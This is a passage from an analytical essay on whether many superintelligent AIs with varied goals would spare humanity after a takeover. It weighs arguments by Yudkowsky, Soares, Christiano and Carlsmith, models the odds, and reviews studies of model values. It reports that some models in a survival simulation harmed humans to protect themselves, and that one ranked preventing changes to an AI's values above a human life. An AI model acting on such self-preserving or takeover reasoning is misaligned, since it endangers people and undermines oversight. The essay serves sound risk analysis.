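A system might also study people for a practical reason. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter argued that many superintelligences would preserve their history and study their origins to help predict the aliens they might meet. Even a system whose only goal was to acquire gold atoms would have this reason, since hostile aliens could take its gold. The commenter thought humans were such an important clue that the study could go on for billions of years.

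Others in the discussion replied that one generation of humans might supply more than enough data. Whether it would depends on how quickly the system learns less from each new generation. Suppose the first generation yields 100 units of useful knowledge and each later one yields half as much as the one before, while the resources needed to sustain a generation could yield 10 units if put to their best other use. The system keeps people for four generations, which yield 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 units, and stops before the fifth, which would yield 6.25. If each generation instead yields 99 per cent as much as the one before, the study lasts for 230 generations, or almost six thousand years, which is long enough to cover the lifetimes of everyone alive today but far short of billions of years.

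The critics also pointed out that the system could get evidence from sources other than existing humans. It could study the history of AIs, which exist anyway, or create new forms of life and experiment on them. It could raise a few humans for the purpose and do without the rest. If it simulated human history instead, the simulations might include the short, painful lives most people led in the past. Because the system's interest in humans is instrumental, that interest would end once something else provided better evidence.

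A system could want to keep relics of the past for their own sake, even if they weren't useful. But museums seldom need their exhibits to be alive. The Australian racehorse Phar Lap died in 1932, and three museums in Australia and New Zealand now hold his hide, his skeleton and his heart. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its history might preserve human brains in amber, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged.

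If the system did insist on living specimens, it would have a reason not to alter them, which curiosity does not provide. It would also have a reason to stop them from changing themselves, just as a conservator who values an old house for its original windows will not let the residents replace them. People in its care might be safe and well fed but permanently bound to the customs of the century in which it took over.

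### Cheaper ways to satisfy a goal

Yudkowsky and Soares argue generally against these hopes in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They use symmetry as their example because, unlike truth or beauty, it doesn't sound like something a kind person would value. Humans are roughly symmetrical and make many wheels, but an AI that valued symmetry could get more of it without keeping them, by rearranging the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical or turning a city into a factory that makes symmetrical objects faster.

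They then make the example more favorable to humanity by supposing that the AI has an odd notion of symmetry on which humans score best. Even then, the people now alive are not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical of them or engineer even more symmetrical ones. It would also have no reason to let them move around freely, since keeping them in storage would take fewer resources and leave room for more.

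Chickens are already in roughly this position. A recording of a hen cannot lay eggs, and people have no more efficient way to make eggs than to keep hens, so chickens do well on the first two questions. They do disastrously on the third, because farmers bred them to lay faster and put on more meat, and some modern chickens have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Yudkowsky and Soares note that pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care at least a little about the chickens themselves, and that a desire for cheap eggs would never produce it.

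One recommended test is to ask what the system wants and how it could get more of that efficiently. People who hope to be useful or interesting to an AI tend to start with the happy outcome and look for a motive that would lead to it. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* applies the same reasoning to Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI, arguing that keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

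This argument is hard to answer for goals that aren't about people. It assumes only that a superintelligence can find a better use for some matter than evolution did. The exception would be a goal that humans serve better than anything else could, and the examples so far suggest that such a goal would have to be about humans in some way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared specifically about human welfare would be a different case. Their argument against relying on that possibility is separate and more open to dispute.

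### Affection and editing

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. This kind of affection would usually require living people, since few dog owners would accept a video in place of their dog.

A system that liked humans as a type could let the present population die and raise a more likeable one, much as someone who loves pugs in general can be content with a new pug. A system attached to the particular eight billion people now alive would not accept replacements.

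An AI that liked humans might still want to change them. Breeders who were fond of pugs gave them such flat faces that many struggle to breathe, and devoted owners have their pets neutered. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives human concern for nature as another example. People who want to preserve wild places might still remove the parasites that cause agony, if they had the technology. An AI's liking for humans would likewise mix with its other preferences, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would enjoy the result.

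Valuing human life more would not stop a system from editing people against their will. The system would also have to value what people want. Suppose it gives each living person a score of 10, adds 3 if that person never quarrels, and subtracts 1 for the edit that stops them quarrelling. An edited person scores 12 and an unedited one 10, so the system makes the edit. If it valued each life at 1,000 instead, the scores would be 1,002 and 1,000, and it would still make the edit. Giving the person's refusal a weight of more than 2 would stop it.

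### Small amounts of kindness

Paul Christiano makes the most careful case for an interest of this kind. In a public exchange with Soares, he described an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would use to help existing weak agents get what they want. He had in mind a very small share, enough for a trivial effort but not a big sacrifice. Soares preferred to call this "pseudokindness" because "kindness" has too many other associations.

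Christiano's account of how people feel about cows shows why the definition matters. If people cared only about how cows look, specially designed cow-shaped objects would satisfy them better than real cows. He thinks people also care, a little, about real cows getting what those cows want. Substitutes would not satisfy that interest, and neither would editing a cow that would object. This kind of interest therefore does well on all three questions, at least in theory.

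Christiano believes that humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weak agents, though only a small part of that would go to cows. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is about $100 million, and animal charities alone spend far more than that. It is uncertain whether AIs would resemble humans in this respect, and Soares doubts that even humans are pseudokind in the sense that Christiano's argument requires.

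Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he would rather spend the same $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, if he could. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would also try to teach it friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. An agent's willingness to spend a little on someone's wishes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will fulfil them, because it may prefer something else that takes about the same resources.

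Animal charities illustrate his point. A shelter that takes in a stray cat feeds it and treats its wounds, but also has it neutered, whether or not the cat would want that. Christiano's figure of one millionth is probably a fair estimate of the share of resources people spend on weak agents, but much of that spending serves human ideas about how those agents should live.

Soares also thinks that pseudokindness is underdefined. He accepts that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he worries that there are many other ways to do it. The AI might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long and careful thought. With a baby, it is unclear even whether satisfying its preferences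 means letting it grow up.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of how an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still ruin them. In one, the AI grants every wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards. Humanity then lasts only until someone wishes for its destruction, and even if just one person in a billion would do so, that is about eight people alive today.

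In another example, the AI decides that bodies take up too much matter, so it digitises everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first people to master the simulation rule it as dictators until the stars die out. The AI might also count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many kinds of caring there are, not to predict what will happen. They call caring about humans in the right way a narrow target.

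Christiano thinks this misrepresents how values work, because most people who tried to help another creature would notice if it hated the help and try something else. He asks Soares to imagine a weaker species that can communicate clearly and is waiting for humans to arrive. Some of its members fear that human help will be as bad as murder. Christiano thinks they would be wrong, because attempts to respect someone's preferences usually include some respect for autonomy, and humans could avoid killing the species without a complete theory of what it would want on reflection.

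Soares replied that he worried less about help people would reject than about help they would accept at each step, until they ended up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. He pointed out that teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. He could believe that a mind would naturally want to grant people's requests within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that it would naturally want to do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way.

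Yudkowsky and Soares list many bad ways an AI could care about people, but a long list does not show that the bad ways are more likely than the good ones. Several of their examples would not happen if the AI explained its plan and stopped when people objected. Most people would object to a rule that lets any stranger wish them dead, and many would refuse to have their brains digitised. Soares finds that most people he meets doubt that a digital copy would be them. An AI that consulted people would therefore probably keep them alive, but consultation offers less protection against a slow drift in which everyone agrees to each step.

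After the exchange, Soares leaned somewhat more towards the view that an AI with stray preferences about existing people would keep them and warp them in some direction it liked, instead of killing them. The outcome also depends on how much of its resources the AI would devote to people. If sparing humanity takes a billionth of all resources, the upper end of Christiano's range, an AI willing to use only a trillionth would provide a thousandth of what is needed, and might do no more than store people's brains. Christiano thinks that whether the AI stores people or lets them live is a serious issue at a trillionth, but that at a billionth nobody has to die.

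*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic about how well humanity would be looked after. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity at all to do the job badly within the resources it sets aside. It could also shape the world around people without making their decisions for them, just as physics governs everything they do without coercing them. This is a good answer to the fear that a kind AI would be clumsy, but it doesn't help if the AI does a perfect job of something that people don't want.

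Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI's goal might keep people alive and well without listing everything they value. The goal could point indirectly at whatever "those creatures are trying to do", or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They think humanity could solve this problem in principle, but that present methods of training AI are far too crude.

### Existing people and better ones

Christiano's definition covers only agents that already exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that a careful thinker would keep this restriction. He suspects that on reflection he would see no reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist and might deserve kindness more. An AI that reached the same conclusion might direct its kindness at some ideal version of a human, which could replace the people alive today.

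*Moral extension risk* raises a similar concern about a superintelligence with strong moral motives. If it believed that its successors to humanity could have many times more moral value, it might see any delay in creating them as a serious loss, and so have little reason to keep people and improve them gradually. Christiano replied to Habryka that this impartiality between existing and possible beings is typical of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total good, but rare elsewhere. He doesn't believe that humans who thought for a long time would give up nearly all of their kindness to those who already exist.

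Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* compares a morality that would replace people in this way to Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a utilitarian with enough power would also have a better use for everyone's atoms, namely whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. The same is true of any agent that values only a favourite arrangement of matter, because existing creatures will almost never be in that arrangement.

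Carlsmith describes niceness as a different kind of value. A nice agent responds directly to the preferences of the agents it meets. If aliens don't want to be killed, a nice agent treats that as a reason in itself not to kill them, even if it dislikes everything they do. Much of this niceness consists of respecting boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and belongings.

Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people whose great passion is making paperclips, which fill their garages and back gardens. Others may think this a waste of good steel, but a liberal society leaves the group alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith applies the same standard to a human who wakes up among peaceful aliens that spend everything on paperclips. Even with the power to take over and use their resources for something better, the human should mostly let them be, and perhaps move to another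 planet.

Restraint of this kind protects people even when a system could find a better use for their matter. A nice system might think that human atoms would be more beautiful, more interesting or even happier in some other form, and still leave them where they are because they belong to someone who objects. It would have the same reason not to edit people without their consent, and keeping a record of a person would not make up for killing them.

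Respect for boundaries protects people only where the system recognises a boundary. Carlsmith admits that boundaries are hard to draw, since philosophers still disagree about what makes something a person's property and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. A system that respected human bodies and homes but treated the sun as unclaimed might surround it with machinery and freeze everyone without crossing a boundary it recognised. Carlsmith's idea of niceness goes beyond leaving others alone and includes actively helping them when that takes few resources.

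A bare duty not to kill is narrower still, and its effects depend on how the system understands it. If the aim is to minimize all killings, including the murders people commit every year, the system could bring the number to zero by locking everyone up separately, or by preventing births until the last people died of old age. If the duty limits only what the system itself may do, the system has no reason to lock anyone up, but it may also let people starve on land that other systems have stripped. To keep people alive and well, the duty would have to cover their food, air, sunlight and freedom to have children, which would make it much the same as Carlsmith's niceness.

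## How likely it is that at least one system has such an interest

Let *p* be the probability that a given superintelligent system has the right kind of interest, one that would keep people alive and well. If there are *N* systems, the probability that at least one of them has it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The second term is the probability that all *N* systems lack the interest. With a hundred systems and a *p* of 1 per cent, it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one system has the interest is about 63 per cent. With a thousand systems, that chance rises to over 99.99 per cent.

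*p* has to account for every condition in premise 4. If one system in five took some interest in people, but only one in twenty of those interests required people to live and do well, *p* would be 1 per cent, not 20 per cent.

The formula also requires the systems to be independent, because it multiplies their probabilities together. Independence means that learning that one system lacks the interest doesn't change the probability that the others lack it. Systems that developers build by similar methods from similar data would not be independent.

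Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that something in the shared training rules the interest out for every system, and that otherwise each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of having it. Each system still has a 1 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one of a hundred systems has the interest is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or just under 10 per cent, and adding a million more systems would not raise it above 10 per cent.

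Suppose a thousand systems descend from five original models, and all the systems in a lineage share one set of goals. There are then only five independent chances. If each is 1 per cent, the probability that at least one system has such an interest is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

| | Number of systems | Chance of at least one suitable system | Average number of suitable systems | Average number if there are any |
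|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 100 | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Shared training may rule the interest out | 100 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Five lineages | 1,000 | 5% | 10 | about 200 |

Systems with similar goals are less likely than diverse ones to include any that find humanity valuable, but if one does, many others probably do too. Two hundred such systems out of a thousand would have much more bargaining power than one or two out of a hundred.

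Uncertainty about *p* has the same effect as shared training. If someone thinks *p* is either zero or 10 per cent, putting the average into the formula overstates the chance whenever there is more than one system. With a thousand systems, the chance is roughly the probability that *p* is larger than one in a thousand. Having many systems therefore raises the chance a lot if *p* is small but not tiny, but does little to offset the possibility that *p* is tiny.

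### Many preferences in one mind

Christiano makes a similar argument about a single mind. He argues that the messier a mind's preferences are, and the less they correlate with one another, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind, in the narrow sense of pseudokindness. For this argument, *N* in the formula is the number of preferences instead of the number of systems.

A mind with a thousand independent preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one kind preference. If all thousand preferences grew out of ten basic drives, and each drive made its preferences either all kind or all unkind, the chance would be only 1 per cent. A mind's complexity therefore makes a kind preference likely only if its preferences come from many different sources.

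A kind preference must also affect what the AI does. Suppose an AI values each unit of energy at 1 if it goes to the AI's main project and at a millionth if it goes to people. If neither value falls as the AI uses more energy, all of the energy will go to the project. People get a share only if each extra unit eventually adds less value to the project, or if the AI's preferences behave like members of an economy, each with its own budget. Christiano suggests the comparison with an economy as one way to measure kindness.

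His main evidence is humans, the only example of highly intelligent minds. They have very diverse preferences and, he estimates, more than a millionth of the relevant kindness. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth, and he found it striking that they could be so sure of a millionfold difference.

A single kind mind can be strong evidence that kindness is common. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that kindness arises in one mind in a million, and 1 per cent confident that it arises in half of all minds. A kind mind is 500,000 times as likely on the second view, so after observing one, this person should be more than 99.9 per cent confident that kindness is common. But the calculation assumes that humans are a random draw from the same pool as AIs, and most of the objections to Christiano are arguments against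 that assumption.

Some critics object that Christiano asks whether AIs would be kind only because humans are kind, and that every species might think its own quirks are common among minds. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind, so humans didn't pick the question because they happen to be kind. The objection would work against a prediction that AIs will like art, since humans would ask about art only because they like it.

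Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, and they understood other people through empathy. As Christiano summarises this view, perhaps 5 per cent of alien species would be nice, and almost no AIs. Christiano thinks a long list of accidents supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have ten factors of their own, and the total of many small factors varies less than a single large one. AIs have some obvious candidates for such factors, since developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for treating users well.

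Other critics say kindness is care for relatives misapplied to other people, or an error that arose because the plan for a brain had to fit into a small genome. Christiano replies that machine learning makes errors too, and that he has seen no persuasive argument that only evolution's errors would produce kindness. Humans can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them. To people who say that nobody knows how to align an AI, he similarly replies that human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

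Christiano finds one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when humans were less intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes intelligent. He thinks this matters only if kindness is a serious handicap in that training, in which case it will eventually disappear. He accepts that the objections could lower the probability of a kind AI to about 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not to around zero.

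Soares summarised the argument as starting from a chance of about 50 per cent, which the peculiarities of human history might reduce to 10 per cent but not to 0.1 per cent. He had come to take more seriously the possibility of an AI that keeps people but warps them, and he thought it plausible that the argument supported at least a one in a thousand chance of this outcome. At one in a thousand, a hundred independent systems would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one that kept people, and a thousand systems would have a 63 per cent chance. The chance of a system that also let people live as they wished would be lower.

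### A thousand AIs with strange goals

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a thousand AIs would be no safer than one if all of them care about "slightly different weird ends". At least some would have to want flourishing people specifically, and keep wanting them after modifying themselves or building successors. In their view, this is too narrow a target for present training methods. In effect, they think the chance *p* that any one AI meets this condition is so small that the number of AIs, *N*, hardly matters. If *p* were one in a billion, for example, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent AIs met it would be about one in a million.

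Their reply also shows why varied goals may not include an interest in people. A thousand systems could all want to fill space with crystals but disagree about the colour. Adding more colours would make their goals more diverse, but still no system would want people.

Optimists can answer that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the answers that human raters prefer. If the first superintelligences grow out of such models, they will be far more humanlike than minds picked at random from all possible ones. Human writing contains plenty of cruelty, but it also shows many people caring about strangers, animals and wild places. A system that inherited even a distorted version of that care would be much more likely to value people than one with random goals.

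This is a good reason to think that *p* is higher than one in a billion, but it doesn't show how much higher. A model could learn to write kindly without caring about anyone. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks where only success counts, which could weaken any motives the models learned from human writing. And if the systems' goals all come from the same small part of the range of possible goals, they are less likely to be independent.

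### How alike current models are

Several experiments have compared the values of current AI models. In the best known, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which outcome it preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a score to each outcome, using this formula for the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y*:

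P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the difference between two outcomes' averages into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent if the averages are equal, and about 84 per cent if the difference equals the square root in the denominator.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples. More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlap.

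*Knowing But Not Doing (2026)* found even closer agreement. Ten leading models chose between values in 3,000 realistic dilemmas, and every pair's choices correlated at 0.99 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants.

That seems to put the models firmly among humans, but *Do LLMs Have Values? (2026)* places their values in a tight cluster outside the overall human range. The nearest human type accounts for only 10.5 per cent of respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and represents the values that society most approves of. The two results may be compatible, because models could rank values much as people do but hold them in an exaggerated form. A correlation does not measure how extreme the values are, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three values correlate perfectly with scores of 10,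 20 and 30.

Models can also agree with one another while disagreeing with people. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), different models' ratings of school lesson transcripts agreed much more with each other than with human experts' ratings. The paper suggests that the models' shared training on internet text is a plausible cause. If models can share a mistaken idea of good teaching, they could also share a mistaken idea of what is good for people, and adding more models would not correct it.

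The evidence from creative writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them, which each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times per request. Randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on its measure of similarity in meaning, while answers to the same request from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

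Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to different requests are a poor baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request scored above 0.8, the level meant to indicate convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some likeness remains unexplained. Neither team measured how alike human answers would be, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

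Their analysis of the metaphors is relevant because the diversity argument depends on rare answers, not typical ones. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. The models offered 37 different comparisons in all, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five models. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river. The variety is therefore weaker evidence that an unusual system will turn up somewhere than it first appears, because a preference that a model can mention among several others may never determine what it does.

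There is also evidence that models inherit values from their ancestors, as in the example of the five lineages. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about communion, such as love and friendship. The difference persisted even when the researchers trained both on the same human preferences in the same way. Lineages can therefore differ in their values, but developers who start from the same model may get similar values however they train it afterwards.

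Behaviour can vary more than these comparisons suggest. *Survival at Any Cost? (2025)* put models in a simulation where they could protect their own survival by harming humans. In one baseline test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B committed no transgressions, while its Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 25. DeepSeek-R1-70B averaged 18 and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.3. These models are now old, but the results show that two models from one developer can behave very differently when human welfare conflicts with their own survival.

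### How current models weigh human lives

The answers current models give imply that human lives matter, though not equally. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for one in another. They did this by fitting a logarithmic curve to the utility of saving different numbers of lives in each country. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

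The exact rates depend heavily on how researchers word the questions. After an online critic reworded them, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Mazeika has also said that the rates move much closer to one when the models can reason before they answer.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this dependence by asking five models to choose between outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices, including those from a separate test of attitudes to countries. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Models still put saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it.

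The details were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and rankings were especially unstable for human life and self-preservation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts. Whether such a system counted as interested in humanity could therefore depend on the task it was given.

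Other experiments give reasons to doubt that these answers reveal what a model would do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* is mainly about a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour. It describes this gap even though its check of whether models prefer saving more members of the same country, religion or animal species to saving fewer found an almost perfect correlation of 0.9998. *Knowing But Not Doing* found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values that models said they held and the values behind their choices, compared with 0.41 for humans. *Beyond Mimicry (2025)*, which tested trade-offs designed for AIs, rarely found coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues give some evidence on the other side, since the largest models picked their highest-scoring outcome in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions.

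The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the same general method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models choose between two well-known people, companies or countries, and one of the questions about people is "Who do you care about more?" A forced choice always produces a ranking, even for a model that cares about nobody. The diversity argument depends instead on how a system compares leaving people alone with using their land and energy for something it wants.

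### What the likeness of models implies

No current model has faced that choice with the power to act on it. A superintelligence may also have had far more training than today's models, or have rewritten its own goals. These experiments are therefore evidence about the goals a superintelligence might start with, but they don't show how much of those goals would survive.

They are also too coarse to settle Christiano's argument. Two models could give the same answers to 3,000 dilemmas even if only one of them would spend a trillionth of its resources on sparing people. Close agreement on ordinary questions therefore doesn't prove that models share all their faint preferences. A model that states a concern for human life also might not keep people alive when it would gain something by not doing so.

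The similarity of current models matters for the diversity argument, and it could help or harm people. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that training on human writing gives every system a suitable interest in people, and a 50 per cent chance that it gives none of them such an interest. The chance of at least one suitable system is then 50 per cent, whether there are two systems or a million. Either every system is friendly and people have nothing to fear from the majority, or none is and no minority would defend them.

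The human-shaped corner of possible goals makes each system more likely to value people, but it also makes the systems alike, which reduces the number of independent chances. This is a problem for optimists who rely on both the corner and diversity. If *p* is 50 per cent and the systems are perfectly alike, the chance that at least one values people is 50 per cent. With a hundred independent systems and a *p* of one in a thousand, it is only about 10 per cent. People are far better off in the first case, but because of the quality of the shared training, and a single system with that training would offer the same chance.

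At least one system would be most likely to have such an interest if the systems shared a broad sympathy for people but differed in their smaller preferences. The sympathy would make a suitable interest fairly common, and the differences would keep one shared flaw from removing it from every system. Research on current models gives some support for the shared sympathy. It provides less evidence about the smaller differences, because the inherited differences that Christian and colleagues found are between whole lineages, and there are few lineages.

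### A mixture of near misses

Even if no system has exactly the right interest, several may come close, and Carlsmith discusses whether that would be enough. He uses "value fragility" for the claim that if one agent optimises the future very hard for its own values, the result will be worth little by the standards of another agent whose values differ only slightly. "Multi-polar value fragility" extends the claim to many powerful agents whose values all differ slightly, none of whom exactly shares the values of the person judging the result.

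One reason to believe the extended claim is that advanced systems might combine their goals and act as a single agent, whose values would also be slightly wrong. Another is that they might divide the universe. Carlsmith imagines one system filling its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, which is no better for someone who values none of these than a universe filled with only one of them.

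Carlsmith examines the common intuition that a world with several powers would be less extreme. One possibility is that rivals stop each system from getting more than, say, 90 per cent of what it could ideally have, which would help if the damage comes mainly from pursuing the last few per cent. He can't find a convincing example, and he points out that a system with rivals can still push for the most its situation allows. Another possibility is that systems that constantly have to deal with one another might produce something healthier than any would alone. He thinks this idea deserves more study but doesn't yet see why the result would be better for someone with no power.

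Suppose that people need food, freedom and company, and that life is worthless to them if they lack any one of these. One system wants people to have food and freedom, another food and company, and a third freedom and company. If the systems divide humanity into three territories, everyone lacks something essential, although each system wants two of the three things people need. If they govern the same people jointly and each insists on the two things it wants, everyone gets all three.

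Joint rule works in this example because the systems' wishes are compatible. If a fourth system wanted people never to leave their homes, this would conflict with freedom, and the outcome would depend on how the systems settled the dispute. Near misses therefore help people more when the systems leave out different things than when they want incompatible things. They don't help if every system leaves out the same thing, as systems with the same training might.

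The likelihood also depends a lot on how close the systems' values are to human ones. Carlsmith warns that paperclips are a misleading example, because a system that wants them has values more than slightly different from ours. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It is much less clear than in the paperclip case how hard such a system would have to pursue its goals before its actions became disastrous. If training on human writing does keep AIs' values similar to human ones, this may be the more realistic case.

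Value fragility is also a claim about how good the whole future would be. By that standard, a future could be a near-total loss even if everyone alive today lived comfortably.

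## What sparing humanity would cost, and whether one system could secure it

A comfortable life for everyone alive today would use very little of what superintelligent systems could eventually own. A system with a reason to keep humans alive might therefore have enough resources to secure their survival, even if it had few compared with other systems. The cost of sparing is the share of all available resources that the systems lose by leaving humans alive. Whether premise 5 of the diversity argument holds depends on this cost and on whether the systems can make and keep a deal about it.

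### The price

Sunlight gives a rough idea of the scale. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and lies at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres from the sun, so it catches this share of the sun's light:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a system that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by just under half a billionth. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't hand $77 to everyone who asks. He could spend that much on an expensive biscuit, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Humanity would also be unlikely to benefit by luck. If Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out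 of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

This is a good reply to people who think the solar system is so large that even indifferent systems would leave the Earth alone. It doesn't refute the diversity argument, which relies on premise 3 for a system that wants to give up the energy needed to spare humanity. That system could give up even less than Yudkowsky's figure. At about 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

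In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thinks the main sacrifice in sparing humanity would be delay rather than lost sunlight. He expects fast-growing industry to wreck the climate, which he finds more important and easier to believe than a shell around the sun. Keeping the Earth livable would therefore mean building more slowly. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that people who share MIRI's view of how fast a superintelligence could build should expect hours or days. This delay accounts for most of his estimate that sparing humanity would take a billionth to a trillionth of all resources. He calls the energy from burning the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

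Delay reduces the resources a system can reach, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies within reach today will later be out of reach. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reachable resources shrink steadily to nothing over ten billion years. Waiting a year would then lose one part in ten billion of them, and waiting a month would lose one part in 120 billion. Both losses are within Christiano's range.

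In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the resources that different kinds of human survival would take. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which he puts at well under a billionth of long-run resources. People kept alive this way might have only a shelter, with the oceans boiling outside. Preserving the Earth would take more, though still probably less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as uploads, or digital copies, might take only a trillionth. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection, so the option that takes the smallest share of resources may not count as survival.

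These estimates all assume that the systems don't mind waiting. A system that values everything 5 per cent less for each year of delay would treat a month's wait as a loss of about 0.4 per cent, which is four million times as large as a loss of one billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a small interest might not save people. He also notes that most impatient AIs would have less reason to take over, since much of the value would be gone by the time they finished.

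The estimates also leave out any advantage an AI might gain from killing people while it is still fighting for control. Christiano thinks this could matter a lot for a weak AI that cannot otherwise be sure of winning. He thinks a very powerful AI could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources.

### Slight caring and a slight share

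Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend much more than that on many goals, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. It seems to follow that an AI which cared even slightly about people would use a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called this inference a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. Even someone who likes variety might be satisfied with their five favourite fruits and never get to apples, their tenth. Likewise, an AI that would rather have humans than not might still prefer one more galaxy, with its hundred billion stars, to one inhabited planet.

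Another commenter made the same point with computing power. By a rough estimate, a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second, and keeping a human comfortable might take 8,000 kilograms of matter, a hundred times the person's weight. Keeping one person alive for one second would then displace about 10³⁹ operations, which all the computers in existence at the time would have needed about three billion years to perform.

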